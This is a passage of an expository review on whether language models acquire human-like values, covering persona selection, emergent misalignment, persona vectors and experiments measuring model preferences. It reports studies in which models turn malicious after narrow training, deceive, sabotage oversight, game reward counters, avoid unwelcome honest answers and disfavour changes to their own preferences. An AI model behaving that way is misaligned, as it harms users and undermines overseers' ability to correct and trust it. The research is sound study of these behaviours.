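Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is their closest link to people and one that comparisons with evolution leave out. This training could give a model human-like concepts, behavior or values, which are easy to confuse. A con man understands honesty well because he has to know what makes people trust him. He also behaves honestly most of the time, such as when he pays for groceries or gives a stranger directions. But he doesn't value honesty, and he lies when it benefits him. A model could similarly have human concepts or behave as people do without holding human values. For the purpose of prediction, a model holds a value if it keeps acting on that value in unfamiliar situations and when doing something else would bring a higher reward.

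There is good evidence that models have human concepts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) gave models passages that convey emotion without naming it, and detected the emotion in their internal activity equally well before and after post-training. Learning to predict text therefore seems to be enough to produce the ability to recognise emotion. But a con man can recognise grief without sharing it or caring about the person, so this ability doesn't show that a model has human-like values.

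The evidence about behaviour is less consistent. According to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose different goals from people while learning a task, and telling them to act like human participants made little difference.

### From many characters to one

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is an account of how human text could give an AI assistant something like values. A *persona* is a character that a language model can simulate, with its own traits, beliefs and aims. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many personas, like Linda and David in section 1. They include real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems.

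Developers can get a crude assistant from such a network before any post-training by giving it a document written as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and having it write the assistant's next reply. One early document of this kind began with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Post-training narrows down who this Assistant is. The base model in effect assigns probabilities to many possible characters, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each training example raises the probability of the kinds of character who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others. Some uncertainty always remains, so the conversation can still shift the character. If a user pastes in dozens of exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, those exchanges are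 strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

Marks and colleagues attribute goals to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network, which is built and trained very differently from a human brain (section 1). However, to simulate a character well, the network has to keep track of the character's personality, beliefs and aims. Human psychology is therefore a reasonable guide to what the Assistant will do, as it is for a character in a novel.

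Proponents of the persona selection model think it is also a guide to the effects of training. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Suppose developers want a model to keep its system prompt secret. They could train it to say that it has no system prompt or that it can't disclose the prompt's contents. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

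This reasoning also gives some support to the prediction that AI systems will resent unpaid work, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject as anthropomorphic. Even without the brain mechanisms behind human resentment, a network could portray the Assistant as a resentful character who sabotages its developer. Marks and colleagues present this only as a possibility.

AI models sometimes borrow from human characters. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Models also borrow from fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. It is very unlikely that anything in post-training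 rewarded an interest in paperclips, but AIs that make them are a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

### When bad code produces a bad character

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this surprisingly broad effect of narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

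In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked the trained models 44 questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice didn't. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original model suggested freelance work when asked for ways to make money quickly. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

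A made-up calculation shows how the persona selection model explains this. Suppose the network initially assigns a 97% probability to a competent and well-meaning Assistant, 2% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose these characters would slip an unrequested security flaw into a program 1%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively. If the user asks for a flawed program, perhaps to use in a lesson, all three are equally likely to write one.

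| Character | Before training | After one flawed program | After two flawed programs | After two that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 97% | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 28% | 33% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 28% | 65% | 1% |

The real effect is much less complete, since models trained on thousands of flawed programs still answer many questions normally. But the last column matches the results of a real technique called *inoculation prompting*. When researchers reword the training requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code without becoming broadly misaligned.

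Inoculation prompting doesn't always remove the bad character. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model with instructions describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well under ordinary instructions, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Instructions that merely mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some degree. The model had learned to be that character under conditions somewhat broader than the researchers had specified.

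The persona selection model might have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a clumsy but kindly Assistant would also have seemed a natural result of the training. The details of the experiment weaken this objection. In the training examples, the model only had to fill in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines always contained a flaw, which looks more like sabotage than carelessness. A related result is harder to dismiss. After training on old-fashioned names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States had 38 states.

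To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, or *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then artificially strengthened each one, a method called *steering*, to see which caused misaligned answers. The feature that had the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other important features respond to sarcasm, which makes sense, since a sarcastic person also gives bad advice on purpose.

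*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models whose weights are public. Steering with these features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. In a search of a million web documents, the text that most strongly activated the features repeatedly included stories about villains and domination.

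These experiments show that human concepts of character shape how a model generalises, but that the result is very unlike a person's character. A month of writing sloppy code would not make a programmer want to rule the world. Wang and colleagues also needed only 120 examples of secure code to make the misaligned model behave almost normally again.

### Looking for characters inside the network

Other researchers have looked for personas directly. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, called *persona vectors*. Pushing the activity along one of these directions strengthens the trait, and instructions or further training can do the same. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that vectors taken from early in pre-training still steer the model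 after all of its post-training. Post-training therefore seems to adjust the strength of traits that already exist in the network rather than build them from scratch.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They told three models to play 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and had them answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They then averaged each model's internal activity for each role and looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. This direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts were at the other. The default Assistant was close to the professional end, but near the middle on the other main dimensions.

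Pushing the models' activity away from the Assistant's end made them more likely to claim another identity, and pushing it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also drift in that direction without intervention, especially in conversations about their own nature or with distressed users. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted far enough to encourage suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within the normal range prevented this. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

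They could compare one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, with its own base model. They ran the finished model's answers through the base model and found almost the same dimensions there. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes between these characters when it reads their answers, which is evidence about its concepts, but it doesn't show that the base model would have behaved like any of them.

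Researchers may also find personas because their methods are designed to find them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that arise later. Wang and colleagues built their sparse autoencoder from pre-training data, so it was best suited to finding concepts from that phase. Lu and colleagues asked for characters, so the map they produced was of characters. In ordinary conversations, the dimensions of that map account for between 19% and 34% of the variation in the networks' activity. Much of the rest probably concerns the topic and grammar of the text, but it could also include a goal unrelated to any character. In one comparison of a network before and after post-training, fewer than 1% of the features were new, though a single new feature could matter a great deal if it represented a goal.

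### Stories about AI and stories about people

If the Assistant is built from characters in the training text, changing the text should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

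They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
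|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to situations that none of them described. The effect also persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good stories. But the model trained on the bad stories also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily suppress bad behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

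These figures come from a choice between two written options. A model may choose the good option because it has read that AI systems do, which is what the hypothesis predicts, but we can't infer from that what it would do in the middle of a long task when the bad option was easier. Results may also depend on how researchers test for the effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar attempt to give a chosen character good values from the start of pre-training. On its multiple-choice tests, the training recipes gave nearly the same results throughout pre-training, and most of the difference appeared only after post-training had tied the model to that character.

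Stories about human beings can also change the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the adviser is insulted and responds with subtly harmful advice. None of the stories includes an AI. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate after an insult was about 1%.

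The Assistant can even pick up tastes that a character never states. In another set of stories, the advisers always gave good help with spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they either enjoyed or disliked the work. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on one version or the other, then had it choose between spreadsheet work and comforting someone. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after stories in which the advisers seemed to enjoy them, 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. Its preference for logic puzzles, which none of the stories mentioned, changed in the same direction.

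The Assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. The researchers gave helpful advisers one odd habit, such as suddenly talking about bees, and dismissive advisers a different one. The Assistant took up the helpful advisers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' in about 10%. It was also more than twice as likely to take up a habit from advisers linked to elite universities, for example by a branded cup, as from otherwise identical advisers linked to less prestigious ones.

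These results support the idea that human characters shape an assistant's preferences, but they don't fit the persona selection model well. The stories contain no information about who the Assistant is, so they shouldn't count as evidence about it. The pre-training text also had no character who gives sensible advice and then talks about bees. It seems more likely that the network learned a general rule about helpful advisers and applied it to the Assistant because the Assistant is one. If so, post-training doesn't select a complete person, and a modeller can't assume that an assistant with a decent person's manners also has a decent person's values.

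### Is anything behind the character?

If something in the network other than the Assistant had its own aims, a perfect understanding of the Assistant would not be enough to predict an AI system's behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether any such thing exists, and describe a range of views.

| View | What is behind the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
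| Operating system | A simulator with no aims, much as the laws of physics have none | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that decides which character to play | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the part |
| Story | A plot in which, for example, a good Assistant gradually becomes corrupt | No |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons | No |

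The router, which selects the character the network simulates, is the least familiar of these. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies. Similarly, a router that learned to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored would pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

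Models usually show no sign of an agent separate from the character they play. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continues the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. One exception is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when given the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, even when nothing in the text suggests that an assistant is speaking.

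The most interesting exception is a coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to calculate how best to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the model has to predict what the user will write. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model still favored the side that led to the harmless task. The base model treated the coin as roughly fair.

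A neutral simulator of users would have no reason to favour the side the Assistant prefers. The result could mean that the network as a whole has acquired the Assistant's preferences. It could also mean that the network now predicts that stories will turn out as the Assistant would like, or that the other characters have taken on the Assistant's traits.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on three families of open models, using 400 versions of the message for each model. The effect appeared in most of the post-trained models and generally grew with their size. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless side only about 54%, while Qwen 2.5 14B gave it 83%. The effect appeared in OLMo 3.1 when developers trained the model to favour the better of two chat replies. It never appeared in a sister model trained on comparisons of reasoning quality.

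The preference also changed when the Assistant changed. After training on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless side about 42%. The requests in that training data were ordinary and harmless, so they were not evidence that users would be more malicious. The coin also tended to be more biased for the pairs of tasks where the Assistant, when asked directly, most strongly preferred the harmless one.

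Nguyen concludes that the Assistant is more than a part the network plays only when it is the Assistant's turn to speak, but that the tests don't show whether the Assistant's traits have leaked beyond its turns or the predictor itself has acquired preferences. Researchers could find out by training models to have quite different characters and checking whether the coin's bias matches each one. On either reading, the Assistant shares the preference behind the biased coin, so the test provides no evidence of a hidden agent with different aims.

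A related philosophical question is which of these things could count as a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the case for personas. Most of the characters a network simulates last only a few lines, but the Assistant and the "evil" character of emergent misalignment recur, and the interpretability studies suggest that each has its own mechanisms. This makes it more reasonable to attribute goals to them than to a character who appears once in a story, though it doesn't establish what those goals are.

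### Predicting drunks while sober

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI on human text does not justify expecting it to have human-like values. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what every drunk in a particular bar will say. She has to know them as individuals, since the average drunk would be a poor guide to any one of them. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. If it did, she would start to confuse one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse.

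Yudkowsky and Soares expect a network to learn how anger works without becoming angry, because it can't predict people by imagining itself in their place, as people do with one another. They write that an AI trained only on kind words might move them both to tears, but its words would still be a performance.

This argument is convincing about pre-training, and Marks and colleagues would accept much of it, since they too hesitate to attribute human goals to the network. But drunkenness is an unusually favourable example, because being drunk would make the network worse at predicting people. Caring about honesty needn't have that effect, so training may not prevent it, though training doesn't obviously produce it either. The argument therefore leaves the question more open than the example suggests.

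The actress's situation also changes after pre-training. Suppose she stops studying the bar, spends the rest of her career playing one conscientious judge, and makes every decision by asking what the judge would do. To predict her decisions, we would need to know the judge's values and could ignore her own, unless she sometimes stepped out of the part. Yudkowsky and Soares think the actress herself is not very human-like, and they ask for a further argument that she comes to resemble the part. The persona selection model offers an alternative in which there may be no actress with aims of her own, only a very good script. The behaviour of current models outside conversations supports that alternative, though a capable agent hiding its aims would also try to leave no sign of them.

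### What more reinforcement learning could change

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why post-training would build on human characters instead of creating a new kind of agent. Post-training may teach a network little that is really new, and reuse is easier. Bats, whales and people have versions of the same forelimb bones because evolution adapted an existing structure. Similarly, a network that can already simulate someone helpful and knowledgeable needs little change to score highly in conversations with users.

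Neither reason is permanent. Networks have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without learning from human games, so reinforcement learning can train a system to pursue a goal skillfully without giving it a human character. A language model that spent most of its training running factories or reading industrial sensors would get less help from imitating people. Reinforcement learning could also keep the character but change what its principles mean. An Assistant that earns higher scores by overstating its success might still describe itself as honest, while its understanding of honesty shifts to allow more and more convenient exceptions.

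So far the link has held up reasonably well. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide, though they did not measure this. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. The model received only scores and no examples of a bad character to copy, but it still sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. However, the experiment was short, and it rewarded something that a familiar type of person does.

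They also trained models to cheat on real programming problems. These models gave no villainous answers on the main test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and their toxic persona feature was more active. A test that checks only for villainous answers could miss this kind of change.

Even if training on human text reliably gave AI systems human-like characters, we would not know which kind of human a given system would resemble. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, which would make it easier to detect but not harmless. A paragraph of instructions can also change the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured how much a single network, Gemma 3 27B, preferred each of 500 tasks while playing fifteen different characters.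 The researchers then selected a set of characters whose preferences differed clearly from the default Assistant's and from one another's.

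## What do measurements of models' preferences show?

Researchers measure an AI model's preferences by giving it choices and recording what it picks. Some ask it to choose between two states of the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. Others offer it two tasks and have it do the one it picks. A third method is to add a drawback to one option and see whether the model still picks it. In this research, a preference is only a disposition to choose one thing over another, which need not involve feeling. Researchers can't infer a goal from these choices without assumptions about how the model chooses (section 2), but they can test whether the choices are regular enough to predict.

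### From choices to numbers

A model that gets the same question ten times may answer "A" seven times and "B" three times. Researchers therefore often fit a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the AI picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

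P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose that the mean utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and that both variances are 1. Dividing 1 by √2 gives about 0.71, and 76% of the bell curve lies below 0.71, so the AI should choose x about 76% of the time. If both variances were 4, it would choose x only 64% of the time.

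Researchers find the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, then check whether these also predict choices left out of the fit. They don't need to ask about every pair. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fixes every variance at 1, ranks 500 items using 12,500 comparisons, a tenth of the number of possible pairs. Researchers can also learn more from one of a model's answers than from one of a person's, because they can use the scores that the model assigns to the possible answers before it produces one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the gap between these scores.

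The fitted numbers have no natural scale, since doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance leaves the predictions the same. A high utility therefore means that a model reliably chooses an outcome over others, not that it cares about it strongly.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a horse to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They described two outcomes in each prompt, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to favour one letter.

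More capable models chose more consistently. They were less likely to change their choice when the options swapped places, and cycles like the one with the pizza slices made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted more capable models' choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as it should be for an expected-utility maximiser. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

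Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but they also gave lower rankings than smaller models did to futures in which their own preferences changed drastically. The most uncomfortable results concerned how GPT-4o valued human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had it compare different numbers of lives from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. The curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Similar curves implied that it would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

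This calculation can produce an exchange rate of ten to one from a mild bias. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the curves for two countries both have a = 0.5 and that one curve is 1.15 higher. Ten lives in the less favoured country then have the same utility as one life in the other, because 0.5 × ln 10 is about 1.15. But if all variances are 1, a model choosing between one life in each country would pick the favoured country only 79% of the time. With a = 0.25, a model that picked it only 66% of the time would have the same exchange rate. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to value lives very unequally, even if its bias between countries is small.

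### When the model can decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using every pair of eleven countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option every time.

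This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o has deep biases between nationalities, but it doesn't disprove it. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. They also compared only one life with one life, so we don't know how GPT-4o would have chosen between ten lives and one. Indifference alone doesn't explain the forced choices either. A model that had no preference and always answered "A" would favour no country overall when each pair was shown in both orders, so something else must have influenced GPT-4o's answers. It may have been a faint association that has an effect only when the prompt rules out the obvious answer, or a preference that training has taught the model not to state. A better test might put the model in charge of simulated ambulances and let it toss a coin whenever two calls seemed equally urgent.

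Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference between two options by giving the same letter whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, always answering "A". But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Counting same-letter answers as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models. These may not be exact ties, however. If GPT-4o still had no preference when the $3,000 was raised to $4,000, it would have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. The example uses only three sums of money, so it can't show which this is.

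Khan and colleagues found that the wording of a question can matter as much as its content. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. They also had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Some of these preferences shifted when the models had to give reasons first, or when the prompt called them career coaches instead of hiring managers.

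Mazeika and colleagues found more stable preferences in their own checks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long passages of computer code before the question. The two sets of results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues compared very different outcomes. Rewording a question is unlikely to make a model prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak, but it can much more easily change the order of two similar cover letters or two neighbouring points on a scale. The broad ranking is therefore more reliable than the fine distinctions, including those that determine the exchange rates between nationalities.

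The option to abstain also affects how well a model's stated values seem to match its decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values models endorse in the abstract with what they choose in specific situations. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the models' forced decisions much better. But when neutral answers were allowed in the specific situations, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the match fell to about zero or below. Anyone who reports that a model does or doesn't act on its stated values therefore needs to say which answers the model could give.

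### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's answer to a hypothetical question has no real consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) wanted to study choices that did, so in *AI Revealed Preferences* they had 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks the models chose.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task and doing twice as much of it. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as inventing silly meanings for acronyms. Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

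In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The table shows some of the results, converted into the chance that a model would choose a question with a particular feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

| Feature of the question | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | 14% |
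| The question is obscene | 7% |

The first two results are what one would expect from models trained to be helpful and harmless, but modellers who relied on developers' stated aims would probably not have predicted the third. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question doesn't have to flatter or disappoint the user.

Nearly all the models' favourite questions were based on essays that models had written when free to choose the subject. These essays were mostly contemplative, on subjects such as memory and silence, and Wang and colleagues then wrote questions that would lead to similar answers. They describe the preference for these questions as "leisure"-seeking. A more mundane explanation is that models choose the questions they can answer most fluently, and these questions were designed to fit what models tend to write anyway.

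It is also debatable whether having to do the chosen task gives the model a stake in its choice. Economists use the same design with people, who know that if they choose the boring job they will have to spend an hour on it. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice has real consequences for a model too. But the hour matters to people because they dislike boredom, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether a model has anything comparable. The design at least shows that a model's choice determines what it does next.

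Preference cycles again became rarer as models became more capable, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with a new set of choices. A third experiment, in which models chose between professional tasks from 44 occupations, provides weaker support. Its trend was no longer distinguishable from chance when Wang and colleagues left out the models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. They also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

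Developers run similar tests and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models chose between pairs of tasks from a collection of 3,600. The best predictors of their choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks and was the first to show a clear preference for tasks that required independent exploration. *Model Welfare*, from the same set of notes, adds that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with emotion concepts in its internal activity. This makes it less likely that the choices were arbitrary, although a network can represent satisfaction without feeling it.

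### Will a model pay for what it prefers?

Scientists who study animal welfare test how strong a preference is by making the animal give something up for it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) adapted this method for three Claude models. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

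Some sessions had no coins. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. In a third set, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the critical one. The table shows the average number of letters two of the models read per session.

| Condition | Opus 4, favourite room | Opus 4, critical room | Sonnet 4, favourite room | Sonnet 4, critical room |
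|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Favourite room costs more | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Critical room pays more | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Without coins, the choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched their stated interests. Opus 4 still slightly preferred its favourite subjects when criticism paid ten times as much, but Sonnet 4 switched to the criticism. The third model, Sonnet 3.7, showed almost no preference until it could earn coins, and then it too mainly chose the critical room.

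Sonnet 4's switch could mean that its interest in consciousness was weak, or that the models were treating the number of coins as a score to increase, since nobody had told them the coins were good for anything. In a few sessions, Opus 4 found that it could earn coins by entering rooms without reading any letters. The models also misunderstood the rules. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck repeating the same actions. The experiment ran only ten sessions in each condition, so it is better evidence that the two models' choices matched their words than of how strong their preferences were.

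Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal or another text for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a country the model had ranked high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

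The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of comparisons with entries written without one. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped, and the resulting entries won 61% of comparisons.

Perhaps the models always do their best, whatever the prize, unless someone asks for more. But their work was worse in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only about 40% of comparisons with entries that had no outcome at stake. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. This suggests that an aversion instilled by training can affect how well a model works, while a ranking inferred from forced choices may not.

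Preferences can still matter when the model is asked to decide something. Zhou and Ackerman mention research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In section 1's terms, a model can prefer one outcome to another without having either as a goal. It may pick one when asked but otherwise do nothing to bring it about.

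### Questionnaires written for people

Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure human wellbeing. Respondents rate how far they agree with 42 statements about matters such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life. They reworded some statements for the models. For example, a statement about enjoying conversations with family and friends became one about valuing thoughtful exchanges with others. Many other models refused to answer most of the questions, because their developers had trained them not to talk about themselves in this way.

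The four models' answers generally changed when the researchers altered something irrelevant, for instance by telling the model to put a flower emoji after every word. The changes weren't purely random, but a person's sense of purpose shouldn't change in response to an irrelevant instruction like this.

The questionnaire assumes that respondents can observe their own states, understand the statements as intended and try to answer truthfully. It also assumes that one respondent answers all 42 items, but in this experiment a separate run of the model, with no memory of the others, answered each one. The scoring relies on patterns found in people. Psychologists add up the answers about autonomy because people who agree with one such statement tend to agree with the others, and because the totals are related to other things about their lives. A model could reproduce the first pattern just because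 it has learned how people answer questionnaires. Training can also determine the answers directly. As Tagliabue and Dung point out, if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none, and if they train a model to say that it suffers, its saying so is not evidence that it does.

Direct comparisons with people are still rare, and Wang and colleagues did not collect any human choices. Khan and colleagues told models to answer survey questions like a typical person from each of fifteen countries. On average, the models' answers differed from people's about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. A prompt optimised using real human answers reduced this to about twice as much, so people from another country would still, on average, be a better guide than a model. Models resemble people more closely in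 some other respects. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later fitted the same kind of curve as people's.

Asking a model about its own values raises another problem, because its developers may have trained it on the answer. Anthropic showed Claude Mythos Preview its constitution, the document describing the values the company wants Claude to have, and asked whether the model endorsed it. The model said yes in all 25 runs, and each time noted that training on such a document might be the reason. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, that model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly asked for its self-reports to be checked against evidence of its internal states. The request is sensible, though training may have produced it too.

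### What a modeller can use

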